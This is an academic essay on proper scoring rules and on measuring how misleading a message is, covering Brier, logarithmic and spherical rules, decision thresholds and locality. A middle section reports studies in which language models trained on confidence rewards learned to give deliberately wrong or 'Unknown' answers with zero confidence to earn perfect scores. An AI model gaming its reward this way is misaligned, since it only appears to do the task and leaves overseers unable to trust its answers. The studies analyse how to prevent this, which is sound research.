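Suppose an encyclopaedia raises a reader's credence in the right answer from 0.50 to 0.90 on forty questions, and on one more question lowers it from 0.50 to one in a trillion. The total misleadingness is −8.85 under the Brier rule and +3.43 under the logarithmic rule, so by the logarithmic rule the encyclopaedia did more harm than good. But if the last credence was one in a billion, which few readers could tell apart from one in a trillion in their own beliefs, the logarithmic total is −3.48, and the encyclopaedia did more good than harm.

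Bickel describes an exam at Stanford in which one near-zero probability could wipe out a student's mark. Students assign probabilities to four possible answers on each of fifteen questions, and the logarithmic rule turns these into marks. A perfect paper earns 100, and a student who gives every answer a probability of 1/4 earns 0. Suppose a student is certain of the right answer on fourteen questions but gives the right answer to the fifteenth a probability of one in a trillion. The total is −32.9, which is lower than the mark for giving every answer 1/4. If that probability were 0.001, the total would be 66.8. Under the Brier rule, on the same scale, a student with fourteen perfect answers can't get less than 82.2.

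The real exam papers show little sign of this. Over five years and 1,030 students, Bickel found a rank correlation of 0.991 between total marks under the logarithmic and Brier rules. But the logarithmic rule determined these students' marks, which gave them a strong reason to avoid near-zero probabilities. Encyclopaedia readers don't have that reason, because they don't expect anyone to score their beliefs.

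### Selten's objection

In *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, the economist Reinhard Selten (1998) defends the Brier rule for comparing how well rival theories predict experimental results. He objects that the logarithmic rule is hypersensitive to tiny differences between small probabilities.

Suppose fifty people take part in an experiment, and one of them presses a very unlikely key by mistake. One theory gave that choice a probability of one in ten thousand, and the other gave it one in ten million. Under the logarithmic rule, the second theory's penalty for that choice is 6.91 larger than the first's. The second theory then scores worse overall even if it gave a 15% higher probability than the first to what each of the other 49 people did. It seems odd to let one mistake decide between the theories, especially if neither was meant to account for such mistakes.

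The objection is at least as strong when the rule scores listeners' beliefs. A theory states its probabilities exactly, but a person who calls an event "practically impossible" might have a credence of one in a thousand or one in a billion. If the event happens, the logarithmic penalties for those two credences differ by 13.8, which is more than twenty times the difference between the penalties for 0.90 and 0.50.

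### Why a tiny credence can matter

One reply to Selten is that a listener may be unable to recover from a near-zero credence. Ordinary updating multiplies her existing credences, so a credence of zero in the truth stays at zero whatever she learns. If her credence is tiny but not zero, she needs a lot of evidence to raise it. Suppose each independent piece of evidence is ten times as likely if the true hypothesis holds as if it doesn't. She then needs three pieces to get from 0.001 to about 0.50, six from 0.000001, and twelve from one in a trillion.

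So the fall from 0.001 to 0.000001 is a setback that the Brier rule's added penalty of 0.002 doesn't reflect. But the argument doesn't support the exact weights of the logarithmic rule either. Reversing the fall from 0.90 to 0.50 takes evidence that favours the truth by 9 to 1, and reversing the fall from 0.001 to 0.000001 takes evidence that favours it by about 1,000 to 1. Measured by the logarithms of these ratios, the second fall takes about three times as much evidence to undo, but the logarithmic rule penalises it about twelve times as much. Few people probably update this strictly anyway, since people who claim to be certain sometimes change their minds.

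Bickel's reply fits Selten's own problem better. Bayesians compare two experts or theories by the ratio of the probabilities each gave to what happened, and the logarithmic rule is the only one that agrees with this practice. If one theory gave an event a probability of 0.5 and another gave it one in a trillion, the event favours the first by 500 billion to 1. On this view, a theory that gave an event zero probability should lose the comparison if the event happens. This is a good reason to use the logarithmic rule to decide which theory is true, but a weaker reason to use it to measure how badly a message misled someone, because a very wrong belief about one question needn't discredit their other beliefs.

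Du points out that the logarithmic rule also measures a gambler's losses. Suppose a gambler bets all her money on every question, splitting it between "yes" and "no" in proportion to her credences, and winning bets pay double. If she puts one trillionth of her money on the right answer, she must then put 90% on the right answer 46 times in a row to get back to where she started. The weight that seemed absurd in the encyclopaedia example is exactly right for her, but most people don't stake everything they own on each belief.

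Du also argues that other rules can penalise a near-zero probability far too lightly. In one of his examples, one forecast is a bell curve centred on −3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another is a bell curve centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 1. If the outcome is −5, the first forecast gave it about 50 billion times the probability density of the second, yet the quadratic rule gives the second a better score because it is more spread out. With a ratio that large, it is hard to see the second forecast as the better guide, though a defender of the quadratic rule could answer that both forecasts did badly and the first was more confident in its mistake.

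Rare dangers are another reason to care about small credences. Serafini and colleagues consider an earthquake risk of 0.001, similar to the estimated risk of an earthquake above magnitude 5.5 near L'Aquila in the days before the one that occurred there. For any true risk above zero and below one half, a forecast of zero has a lower expected Brier penalty than any forecast more than twice the true risk, but its expected logarithmic penalty is infinite.

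Serafini and colleagues suggest that the logarithmic rule may suit alarm systems, where overconfidence can be fatal, and that the Brier rule may be adequate where overconfidence is less dangerous. They also warn that a few observations can have too much influence on unbounded measures, which is similar to Selten's objection. How much a small error in estimating a small risk matters depends on what people will do about the risk.

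### What a floor changes

An analyst who uses the logarithmic rule can avoid infinite scores by raising any credence in the true option that is below a floor, such as 0.001, to that floor before scoring it. With a floor of 0.001, the maximum penalty is 6.91. A fall from 0.50 to one in a trillion then adds about as much penalty as 11 falls from 0.90 to 0.50, instead of 46, and a fall from 0.001 to 0.000001 adds none.

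With this floor, however, the rule is no longer proper. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to forecast news events, and they prove this for one of the scores they tested. When a bad event's true probability is below the floor, forecasting that probability and forecasting zero get the same maximum penalty if the event happens, because the floor raises both to 0.001. If it doesn't happen, forecasting zero gets a perfect score and forecasting the true probability gets a slightly worse one. Forecasting zero therefore never scores worse and nearly always scores better.

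Suppose a patient rightly gives a credence of 0.0005 to a serious reaction to a drug, and someone tells her that such a reaction is impossible. If she believes this, her expected penalty under the rule with a floor falls from 0.00395 to 0.00345. The false reassurance therefore counts as informative, although it replaced a correct credence with a wrong one. Without the floor, her expected penalty would become infinite.

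The problem also affects credences above the floor. With a floor of 0.001, a listener whose credence is exactly right improves her expected score by moving to zero whenever the true risk is below about 0.0027. At a true risk of 0.002, for example, moving to zero raises her penalty by 0.69 if the event happens and lowers it by only 0.002 if it doesn't, but she still gains on average because the event is so unlikely.

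For yes/no questions, one solution is to score any credence below 0.001 as 0.001 and any credence above 0.999 as 0.999. The patient's move from 0.0005 to zero then doesn't change the score, since both credences count as 0.001. The rule is proper again, but not strictly proper, and it can't detect false reassurance about any risk smaller than one in a thousand.

Ye and colleagues used the Brier rule, which needs no floor, for their main experiments. Under this rule, the patient's false reassurance is misleading by only 0.00000025, which would be negligible in almost any average.

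### Rewarding an AI for its confidence

Unbounded penalties have also caused trouble in training language models. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer a question and state the probability that their answer is right. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a Brier penalty on the stated probability. They also tried a logarithmic penalty, which is unbounded, and show that it can reward a model for choosing a worse answer.

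Let p be the chance that an answer is right. Both penalties are strictly proper, so the model does best to state a confidence of p. With the logarithmic penalty, its expected reward is then

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is 1 + ln(p / (1 − p)), which is negative when p / (1 − p) is less than 1/e. The expected reward therefore falls as p rises from 0 to 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27, and then rises. An answer with a 25% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.31, and one with a 10% chance has −0.23, so a model that can choose between them does better to give the less likely answer. It does better still to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and report a confidence of 0, which earns exactly 0.

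With the Brier penalty, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², which rises all the way from 0 to 1.

The difference comes from the penalty for uncertainty. A model that is sure its answer is wrong has no uncertainty about it, and a better answer introduces some. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected penalty for this uncertainty rises more and more steeply the closer p is to zero, without limit, so a fixed bonus for being right can't offset it there. Raising the bonus from 1 to 5 would shrink the range in which the expected reward falls, ending it at about p = 0.007, but no finite bonus would remove it.

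Damani and colleagues tested this on a task designed to keep the model uncertain. Each problem had five options with hidden probabilities. The model saw up to five random draws and had to predict the next one, but the instructions allowed it to answer −1 with a confidence of 0. With the logarithmic penalty, it learned to give that answer almost every time, which resulted in 0% accuracy and perfect confidence scores. With the Brier penalty, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, and its stated confidence was off by about 0.02 on average.

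No such collapse occurred on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty got 59.5% right, compared with 62.1% for the model trained with the Brier penalty. Damani and colleagues think the outcome depends on the data and model size. The instructions for the first task also mentioned the loophole, which may have made it easier to find.

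### When a bounded penalty fails too

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a bounded penalty is not always safe. If the bonus for a right answer stays at 1 and the Brier penalty doubles, the expected reward for an honest confidence p is p − 2p(1 − p), or 2p² − p. This falls until p reaches 0.25 and stays negative until p reaches 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0, so a model with less than an even chance of being right does better by giving one. With the logarithmic penalty, the same is true below about 0.648.

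Tan and colleagues also prove a condition for avoiding this when the rewards are proper. As the stated confidence approaches zero, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. With a Brier penalty multiplied by k, the right answer earns 1 − k and the wrong one earns 0, so k can't be more than 1. A logarithmic penalty fails the condition because the reward for a right answer falls toward minus infinity when the model gives near-zero credence to something true.

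They then trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on several sets of questions. One was a version of HotpotQA with two passages missing from each question, which made some questions much harder. Another was DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
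|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 |
| With Brier penalty | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 |
| With Brier penalty doubled | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| With logarithmic penalty | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| With logarithmic penalty × 0.19 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 53.3 |

The doubled Brier penalty and the full logarithmic penalty both seriously reduced accuracy. On HotpotQA the proportional loss was largest on the hard questions, as one would expect if the model was giving up on the questions it was least likely to get right. But the theory doesn't predict every case. On the original HotpotQA, with no passages missing, both penalties left accuracy within about one percentage point of the model trained on right answers only.

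The last row multiplies the logarithmic penalty by 1/ln 202, about 0.19. The expected reward then falls only while p is below 1/203. Tan and colleagues suggest avoiding this range by limiting confidences to between 1/203 and 202/203.

A penalty can be unbounded and still satisfy their condition. One of their rewards gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as c approaches 1, while right and wrong answers both get about 0 when c is near 0. The expected reward for stating confidence honestly always rises with the probability of being right. Training with this reward kept accuracy on the modified HotpotQA close to normal, at 61.1% on easy questions, but accuracy on easy DeepMath problems was only 33.1%, so satisfying the condition doesn't guarantee good results.

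Late in training with the unsafe rewards, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A reader who trusts that confidence concludes that "Unknown" isn't the right answer. That conclusion is true, so the reply isn't misleading on that point under any of the three rules. The penalty depends only on what the reader should believe about the answer the model chose. A model can therefore avoid misleading anyone, and get a perfect confidence score, by giving an answer that contains no information about the question.

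## The decisions behind each scoring rule

For yes/no questions, every proper scoring rule is equivalent to a weighted average of the losses a listener would have in a range of simple decisions, and the rules differ only in the weights. A message can count as misleading under one rule but not another only if it would improve some of those decisions and worsen others.

### One decision

In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) imagines Alice deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it on a dry day makes her 2 units worse off than leaving it at home, and leaving it at home on a rainy day makes her 3 units worse off than taking it. If her credence in rain is x, she expects to lose 2(1 − x) by taking it and 3x by leaving it, so she should take it if x is above 2/5.

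That 2/5 is her threshold. It equals the loss from acting needlessly divided by the sum of the two losses, so minor precautions against serious harms have low thresholds and drastic steps have high ones. If we rescale the losses to add to 1, a person with threshold t loses t by acting needlessly and 1 − t by failing to act when she should have.

These losses can serve as a scoring rule. With a threshold of 0.4, a credence of 0.3 scores 0.6 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, while a credence of 0.9 scores 0 if it rains and 0.4 if it doesn't. The rule is proper, because anyone who acts on her own credence expects to lose no more than she would by acting on a different one. It isn't strictly proper, because credences of 0.5 and 0.9 lead to the same choice and so get the same score.

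### Averaging over many decisions

An onlooker usually doesn't know what the listener will use her credence for, so it makes sense to average over thresholds. Let w(t) be the weight on threshold t, and let x be the listener's credence in "yes". If the answer is yes, she loses 1 − t at every threshold above x, because she fails to act. If the answer is no, she loses t at every threshold below x. Her score is therefore

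if yes: the integral from x to 1 of (1 − t) w(t) dt

if no: the integral from 0 to x of t w(t) dt

With a constant weight of 2, the two integrals are (1 − x)² and x², which give the Brier rule. With w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), the first integral is that of 1/t, which gives −ln x, the logarithmic rule. The weight w(t) = (t² + (1 − t)²)^(−3/2) gives the spherical rule.

M. J. Schervish proved in 1989 that essentially every proper rule for yes/no questions has this form, and that any set of nonnegative weights gives a proper rule. The rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has some weight. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, trace a version of this result for smooth rules to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966. They interpret the weights in terms of the costs of the two kinds of mistake and show how to choose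 weights for a purpose. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) gives the weight w(t) as the second derivative of G, the convex function behind the rule's divergence, so w(t) measures how sharply G curves at t. For the Brier rule, G(x) = x² − x, which curves equally everywhere.

Here are the weights at four thresholds, relative to the weight at 0.5:

| Threshold | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
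|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.72 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 2.78 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 25.3 | 0.36 |

The logarithmic rule puts far more weight than the others on decisions where a small risk matters, and this weight rises so steeply near probabilities of 0 and 1 that the rule's penalties are unbounded. The spherical rule puts the most weight on decisions that depend on whether "yes" is more likely than "no".

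### A warning about a side effect

Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.10 that a drug will give a patient a certain side effect. The patient's credence starts at 0.02, and a warning raises it to 0.25.

Suppose also that the side effect would do her £100 worth of harm, and that a £5 tablet would prevent it. The threshold for taking the tablet is 0.05. The expected harm is £10 by the informed credence, so the tablet is worth taking. She would have skipped it before the warning but takes it afterwards, which saves her £5 on average. But if the only way to avoid the side effect is to switch to another drug at a cost of £20, the threshold is 0.20, and switching isn't worth it. She wouldn't have switched before the warning, but afterwards she expects £25 of harm and switches, which costs her £10 on average.

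The same calculation works for any threshold. If b is the informed credence, acting has an expected loss of t(1 − b) and not acting has an expected loss of (1 − t)b. The difference is t − b. So if t lies between b and the listener's credence, she makes the wrong choice, and her avoidable loss is the distance between t and b. At any other threshold she chooses as the evidence recommends and has no avoidable loss. The weighted total is the rule's divergence:

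D(b, x) = the integral of |t − b| w(t) dt over the thresholds between b and x

Before the warning, the patient would choose wrongly at thresholds between 0.02 and 0.10. After it, she would choose wrongly at thresholds between 0.10 and 0.25. The verdict depends on how much weight each range gets:

| Rule | D before | D after | Expected misleadingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.0064 | 0.0225 | +0.0161 |
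| Logarithmic | 0.0843 | 0.0725 | −0.0118 |
| Spherical | 0.0037 | 0.0201 | +0.0164 |
| Beta, α = 1, β = 3 | 0.0029 | 0.0072 | +0.0043 |
| Beta, α = 1, β = 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0016 | −0.0005 |

The warning is helpful under the logarithmic rule and misleading under the Brier and spherical rules. The last two rows belong to the beta family, which Buja and colleagues introduced so that an analyst could choose which thresholds to emphasise. Its weights are

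w(t) = t^(α − 1) × (1 − t)^(β − 1)

Setting α and β to 1 gives the Brier rule, up to a constant, and setting both to 0 gives the logarithmic rule. When both are positive, the weighted average threshold is α/(α + β), and the weights cluster more tightly around it as α and β grow. With α = 1, the warning is misleading when β = 3 (an average threshold of 0.25) and helpful when β = 10 (about 0.09).

Researchers have used such weights to adapt a rule to a practical setting. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposes uneven weights for judging medical risk predictions, where a missed disease and a false alarm rarely do equal harm. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies the beta family to the step-by-step confidence of AI agents. A measure can also have weights that nobody chose. One common measure of a medical test is how often it ranks a random sick patient above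 a random healthy one. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) reports the statistician David Hand's result that, for well-calibrated predictions, this measure also amounts to an average over decisions, but with weights that make little practical sense.

### When every rule must agree

Suppose instead that the warning had moved the patient from 0.02 to 0.07. She would now choose correctly at thresholds between 0.02 and 0.07 and choose as before at all others, so the warning is helpful under every strictly proper rule. A warning that moved her from 0.07 to 0.02 would be misleading under every such rule. More generally, Buja and colleagues show that moving a credence further from the informed credence, in either direction, never improves the expected score under any proper rule.

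Suppose a message moves the listener's credence from one side of the informed credence to the other. The thresholds at which she used to choose wrongly lie on the side where she started, and those at which she now chooses wrongly lie on the side where she ends up. A scoring rule with nearly all its weight on the old range makes the message helpful, while one with nearly all its weight on the new range makes it misleading. A little weight everywhere else keeps either rule strictly proper. So for a yes/no question, all strictly proper rules agree on whether a message is misleading if the listener's credence stays on one side of the informed credence. If it crosses, the message is helpful under some strictly proper rules and misleading under others.

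When the truth is known, the benchmark is 0 or 1, so no credence can go past it and the rules always agree.

A crossing doesn't always mean a serious dispute. A message that moves the patient from 0.02 to 0.101 overshoots only slightly. If the weight is constant within each range, the message counts as misleading only when the weight between 0.100 and 0.101 is more than 6,400 times the weight between 0.02 and 0.10. Only someone with a very particular decision in mind would use such a rule.

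### Murphy diagrams

An onlooker can avoid choosing weights by plotting the average loss at every threshold, with the threshold on the horizontal axis. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) calls this graph a Murphy diagram, after diagrams Murphy drew in 1977 to show what forecasts were worth to people facing different costs.

We can plot the patient's avoidable loss against the threshold. The curve for her original credence jumps from 0 to 0.08 at a threshold of 0.02, then falls in a straight line to 0 at 0.10. The curve for her new credence starts rising at 0.10, reaches 0.15 at 0.25 and drops back to 0. The warning therefore helps her with precautions whose thresholds are between 0.02 and 0.10, and hurts her with those between 0.10 and 0.25. To get the divergence of either credence under a scoring rule, we multiply the height of its curve at each threshold by the rule's weight there and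 take the area underneath.

With a record of many messages, the onlooker can draw the two curves from outcomes alone. At each threshold, she finds the needless and missed actions that the listeners' credences would have led to before and after the messages, then averages the losses. If the "after" curve is never higher than the "before" curve, the messages helped on average under every proper rule. If the curves cross, the messages helped under some rules and hurt under others, and the diagram shows which decisions account for the difference.

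*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which compares ways of combining probability estimates, numerically checks the link between cost curves and the logarithmic scoring rule. The weighted area between the cost curves of averaging and of an ideal forecaster is 0.0891 bits per round, which matches the difference in their logarithmic scores to four decimal places.

### Listeners who misread messages

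Economists have reached a similar condition by asking when information can harm someone who misinterprets it. In *Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication*, Braghieri (2023) measures the value of a signal as the listener's average gain from acting after seeing it rather than before. The listener chooses her actions using her own credences, but her average gain is calculated using the true probabilities.

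In one of his examples, a British driver wants to enter a German car park that has two gates. The right-hand gate is the entrance in 80% of German car parks, but she thinks it is in only 20%. Without signs, she takes the left-hand gate and chooses correctly 20% of the time. If she reads German, the signs raise this to 100%, so they help her more than they would a driver who knew the true frequencies. If she thinks *Ausfahrt*, "exit", means "entrance", they lower it to zero.

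Braghieri's value of a signal is the negative of expected misleadingness, averaged over the possible signals, with the decision itself as the scoring rule. For a yes/no question and a signal with two possible values, he proves that a listener who doesn't ignore the signal is safe in every decision if and only if her credences after the two signals lie between the credences the signals actually support, and in the same order.

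Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a test comes back positive for 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. A positive result should raise a patient's credence that he has the disease from 0.10 to 0.50. A patient who moves only to 0.30 reacts too weakly, but none of his decisions get worse. One who moves to 0.90 reacts too strongly, and he might agree to an operation that makes sense only above 0.70. Braghieri cites recent experiments in which people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If that pattern is general, messages that carry weak evidence are the most likely to harm a listener's decisions, and the choice of scoring rule is most likely to change whether those messages count as misleading.

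A single threshold can't describe every decision among three or more options, but these decisions are still linked to scoring rules. Parry and colleagues show that any decision problem yields a proper rule, which scores credences by the loss from the action that looks best given those credences. Braghieri's result also extends in part. If the listener moves some of the way along the straight line from her old credences to the informed ones, none of her decisions gets worse. Suppose she switches from action A to action B. Then B is at least as good as A by her new credences and was no better by her old ones. The new credences are a weighted average of the old and the informed ones, and expected losses average in the same way, so B must be at least as good as A by the informed credences.

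If her new credences lie off that line segment, there is some decision that she used to get right and now gets wrong. When the truth is known and there are three options, most messages move her credences off the segment, so the rules disagree much more often than they do about yes/no questions.

In the murder case, Tom is guilty, and Harry's alibi moves the listener's credences in the guilt of Tom, Dick and Harry from (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) to (1/4, 3/4, 0). The Brier rule gives equal weight to every threshold for acting against each man. At thresholds between 0.43 and 0.75, the listener would now wrongly act against Dick, which adds 0.379 to the score. She would no longer act against Harry at thresholds below 0.43, which subtracts 0.184, and she would rightly act against Tom at thresholds between 0.14 and 0.25, which subtracts 0.172. The total is the rise of 0.023 that Lewis and Fallis found implausible.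 A detective deciding whom to question would probably welcome the alibi, but one who arrests a suspect as soon as her credence in his guilt passes 0.6 would now arrest Dick, who is innocent.

### Accuracy as expected practical loss

Levinstein uses Schervish's theorem to argue that accuracy is valuable because people act on their credences. A person who doesn't yet know which decisions she will face can still calculate the expected practical loss of any credence by averaging over the possible decisions. The weight on each threshold is the probability density of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the expected stakes. The resulting scoring rule is proper, and it is strictly proper unless she is certain that no decision will have a threshold in some range.

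This gives a reason for requiring strict propriety, which Levinstein thinks is hard to justify by closeness to the truth alone. It also implies that no single rule is right for every question. If someone will offer you a bet that pays $2, at a price drawn uniformly between $0 and $2, the Brier rule fits exactly. For rain, Levinstein thinks the spherical rule is a good approximation, because his decisions about umbrellas and picnics mostly depend on whether rain is more likely than not.

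His example of a house fire also bears on Selten's complaint about tiny probabilities. He might pay very different amounts for insurance if his credence that his house will burn down were 0.01 rather than 0.0001, so the logarithmic rule fits well in that range. But he would act the same at one in a million as at one in ten million, so the right rule must stop resembling the logarithmic one somewhere between those two ranges.

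The choice of rule can affect which of two messages a listener should ask for. Suppose Alice gives her baseball team an even chance of having won. She can find out who pitched, which will move her to 0.75 or 0.25, or she can take a 20% chance of learning the result and an 80% chance of learning nothing. Her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.1875 if she asks about the pitcher and 0.2 if she takes the gamble, so she should ask about the pitcher. Her expected logarithmic scores, where lower is also better, are 0.562 and 0.555, so under that rule she should take the gamble.

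### Stakes that depend on the answer

How much an error matters can depend on what is true. Levinstein (2019) used this to object to philosophers who treat accuracy as valuable in itself. Janda (2023) responds to that objection in *A scoring rule and global inaccuracy measure for contingent varying importance*.

Suppose errors about rain matter three times as much if it does rain. Tripling the Brier score on rainy days to reflect this makes the rule improper, because someone with a credence of 0.5 would expect a penalty of 0.5 if she kept it and only 0.375 if she raised it to 0.75. Levinstein proved that no measure can give errors different importance in different circumstances if it adds up scores for separate propositions, varies smoothly, rewards closeness to the truth and is proper.

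Janda answers by starting with an improper rule, chosen so that the weights make it strictly proper. A simple example replaces the credence x with y = 3x/(1 + 2x), then assigns a penalty of 3(1 − y)² if it rains and y² if it doesn't. Someone with a credence of 0.5 expects a penalty of 0.375 if she keeps it and 0.42 if she raises it to 0.75, and keeping 0.5 minimizes her expected penalty.

This works because people should take precautions at lower credences if losses on rainy days triple. Alice's losses become 2 and 9, so her threshold falls from 0.40 to 0.18. Replacing x with y makes the same adjustment at every threshold.

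But the unweighted part is an odd measure of inaccuracy. For a credence of 0.5, it gives 0.06 if it rains and 0.56 if it doesn't, though the credence is equally far from the truth either way. This makes it hard to describe the final score as inaccuracy multiplied by importance. Levinstein's practical account doesn't depend on that description, because stakes that vary with the answer only change the thresholds.

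### Misled but better off

Even if accuracy matters only because of decisions, misleading someone may not be the same as making her decisions worse. Suppose the patient's only choice is whether to take the £5 tablet, and her doctor tells her that the risk is 0.60 when it is 0.10. If she believes this, she takes the tablet, as she should. The doctor has improved the only decision at stake, but most people would say the doctor misled her for her own good. A rule that covers only this decision gives the same score to a patient who believes 0.60 as to one who believes 0.10.

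A defender of the practical account can reply that the patient may face other decisions later, so a strictly proper rule is still the right one. This reply works for risks that people act on, but less well for beliefs that guide no action. Levinstein's example of an unimportant question, whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd, gets almost no weight on his account. By the same reasoning, someone who comes to believe a false story about a long-dead king was hardly misled at all. It seems better to say that the story misled her about something unimportant, and to judge how badly she was misled separately from how much the subject matters.

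On the practical account, whether a message misleads also depends on facts other than the listener's beliefs. Two patients can start with the same credence, hear the same warning and end with the same credence, yet the warning misleads only the one who has an expensive alternative available. For a public warning, one could use the spread of thresholds across the audience. That is a sensible way to decide whether to issue the warning, but it doesn't identify which listeners ended up with worse beliefs.

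Braghieri avoids the problem by defining deception in terms of the speaker's intentions and the listener's beliefs, and treating its effect on the listener's welfare as a separate question. Levinstein also stops short of the full reduction. He values credences before any particular decision is in view and allows that someone may yet find a purely epistemic defence of proper rules. The theorem is compatible with either view, since someone could give extra weight to thresholds near 0.10 just because they think the difference between 0.05 and 0.15 is worth understanding. But anyone who uses a strictly proper rule is committed to some set of weights, and the weights in the Brier and logarithmic rules were not chosen for any particular listener.

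## Arguments that one rule is the right one

A rule chosen to fit the listener's decisions differs from listener to listener. Other writers have tried to prove that one rule is right for everybody. They start from a property that, they argue, any good measure of inaccuracy should have, and show that only one strictly proper rule has it. The proofs are valid, so the dispute is about whether a measure of misleadingness needs the property.

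### Counting only credence in the truth

A rule is local if its score depends only on the listener's credence in the true option. All three rules are local on yes/no questions. With three or more options, the logarithmic rule and its constant multiples are the only smooth, strictly proper rules that are local. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* gives a short proof of this result and credits it to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966.

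Suppose the informed credences are b₁, b₂ and b₃, and a listener who gave credence x to the true option scores f(x). Her expected score is

b₁f(p₁) + b₂f(p₂) + b₃f(p₃)

Strict propriety requires this to be lowest when her credences match the informed ones. At that point, the effects of moving a tiny amount of credence from the second option to the first must cancel, so

b₁f′(b₁) = b₂f′(b₂)

where f′ is the slope of f. With three options, b₁ and b₂ can vary independently as long as they leave something for b₃. So x f′(x) must have the same value for every x. If we call that value −k, then f′(x) = −k/x, and f(x) = −k ln x. With two options, b₂ is always 1 − b₁, and many other functions satisfy the equation, including (1 − x)².

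McCutcheon also shows that the result holds even if f isn't smooth, provided that the score always improves as credence in the truth rises. For continuous quantities such as temperature, Parry and colleagues find other proper rules whose scores also depend on the slope and curvature of the forecast curve at the actual value.

In a 2015 blog post, Brian Knab and Miriam Schoenfield held that a person's accuracy depends only on how much credence she gives to the true theory and how much she gives to false ones, not on how she spreads her credence over the falsehoods. A rule that scores accuracy this way is called local. Suppose the first of three theories is true, and a message moves a listener's credences from (0.3, 0.35, 0.35) to (0.3, 0.7, 0). Her logarithmic score stays at 1.204, but her Brier score worsens from 0.735 to 0.980 and her spherical score from 0.482 to 0.606. On Knab and Schoenfield's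 view, the message didn't mislead her, although she was undecided before and is now 70% confident of a falsehood.

Dunn's view that concentrating credence on one falsehood is a loss supports the other side. So does convexity, the principle that if two sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the credences halfway between them are more accurate than either. Here (0.3, 0.7, 0) and (0.3, 0, 0.7) are equally inaccurate because they are mirror images, so by convexity (0.3, 0.35, 0.35), which is halfway between them, is more accurate.

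Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence*, supports convexity with an example. Someone has a credence of 0.1 that a ball drawn from an urn is black, and it is black. It seems bad for her to take a pill that would raise or lower that credence by 0.01 at random. McCutcheon agrees, since under the logarithmic rule a fall to 0.09 worsens her score more than a rise to 0.11 improves it. But he sees no risk in a pill that leaves credence in the truth unchanged and only moves credence between two falsehoods.

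His informal case for the logarithmic rule is that it measures how much a person still has to learn. Someone who gives equal credence to 1,024 numbers can find the right one with ten questions that each halve the possibilities, and her logarithmic score in base 2 is 10. This measure is attractive if being misled means being set back in a search for the truth, but less so if people act before the search is over. Schoenfield herself later took more interest in the spread, which she notes can matter in practice to someone who doesn't know which decisions they will face (Schoenfield 2022).

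McCutcheon has a stronger argument, which concerns beliefs that the outcome doesn't test. Someone tosses a coin, and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. The possible outcomes are heads, tails with a six, and tails with another number. Beatrice's credences are (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) and Amy's are (0.70, 0.10, 0.20). They agree about the coin, but if the die is rolled, Beatrice thinks the probability of a six is one half and Amy thinks it is one third. The coin lands heads. Beatrice's Brier score is 0.135 and Amy's is 0.140, so Amy gets a worse score even though she and Beatrice disagree only about a die that was never rolled.

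The result looks worse when a message is involved. Suppose Amy is right about the die, and a friend who has tested it persuades Beatrice to adopt Amy's credences. Under the Brier rule, the advice is helpful by 0.005 when the informed credences are the benchmark, but it counts as misleading every time the coin lands heads. An onlooker who uses the Brier rule to score single outcomes will therefore usually misjudge the friend. The logarithmic rule counts the advice as neutral after heads.

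This argument is convincing for coins and dice, where the listener's opinion about the die can be right even though the coin landed heads. It is less convincing for a murder, because if Tom did it, a listener who becomes 70% confident of Dick's guilt has a false suspicion of Dick, not just an untested opinion about who would be guilty if Tom were innocent. Du, who favours the logarithmic rule, also grants that the definition of locality doesn't by itself show that local rules are better.

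### Adding up independent questions

If a listener treats two questions as independent, her logarithmic score for the pair is the sum of her scores for each question. This is because her credence in the right pair of answers is the product of her credences in the two right answers, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

McCutcheon shows with an example that the Brier rule lacks this property. A listener gives rain a credence of 1/2 in New York and 1/2 in Tokyo, and a message moves her to 1/3 and 4/5. It rains in both cities. We can score the cities separately and add the results, or score her credences in the four combinations of weather, which move from (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) to (4/15, 1/15, 8/15, 2/15). The misleadingness of the message is then:

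| Rule | Cities scored separately | Combinations scored together |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | −0.016 | +0.094 |
| Logarithmic | −0.065 | −0.065 |
| Spherical | −0.003 | +0.066 |

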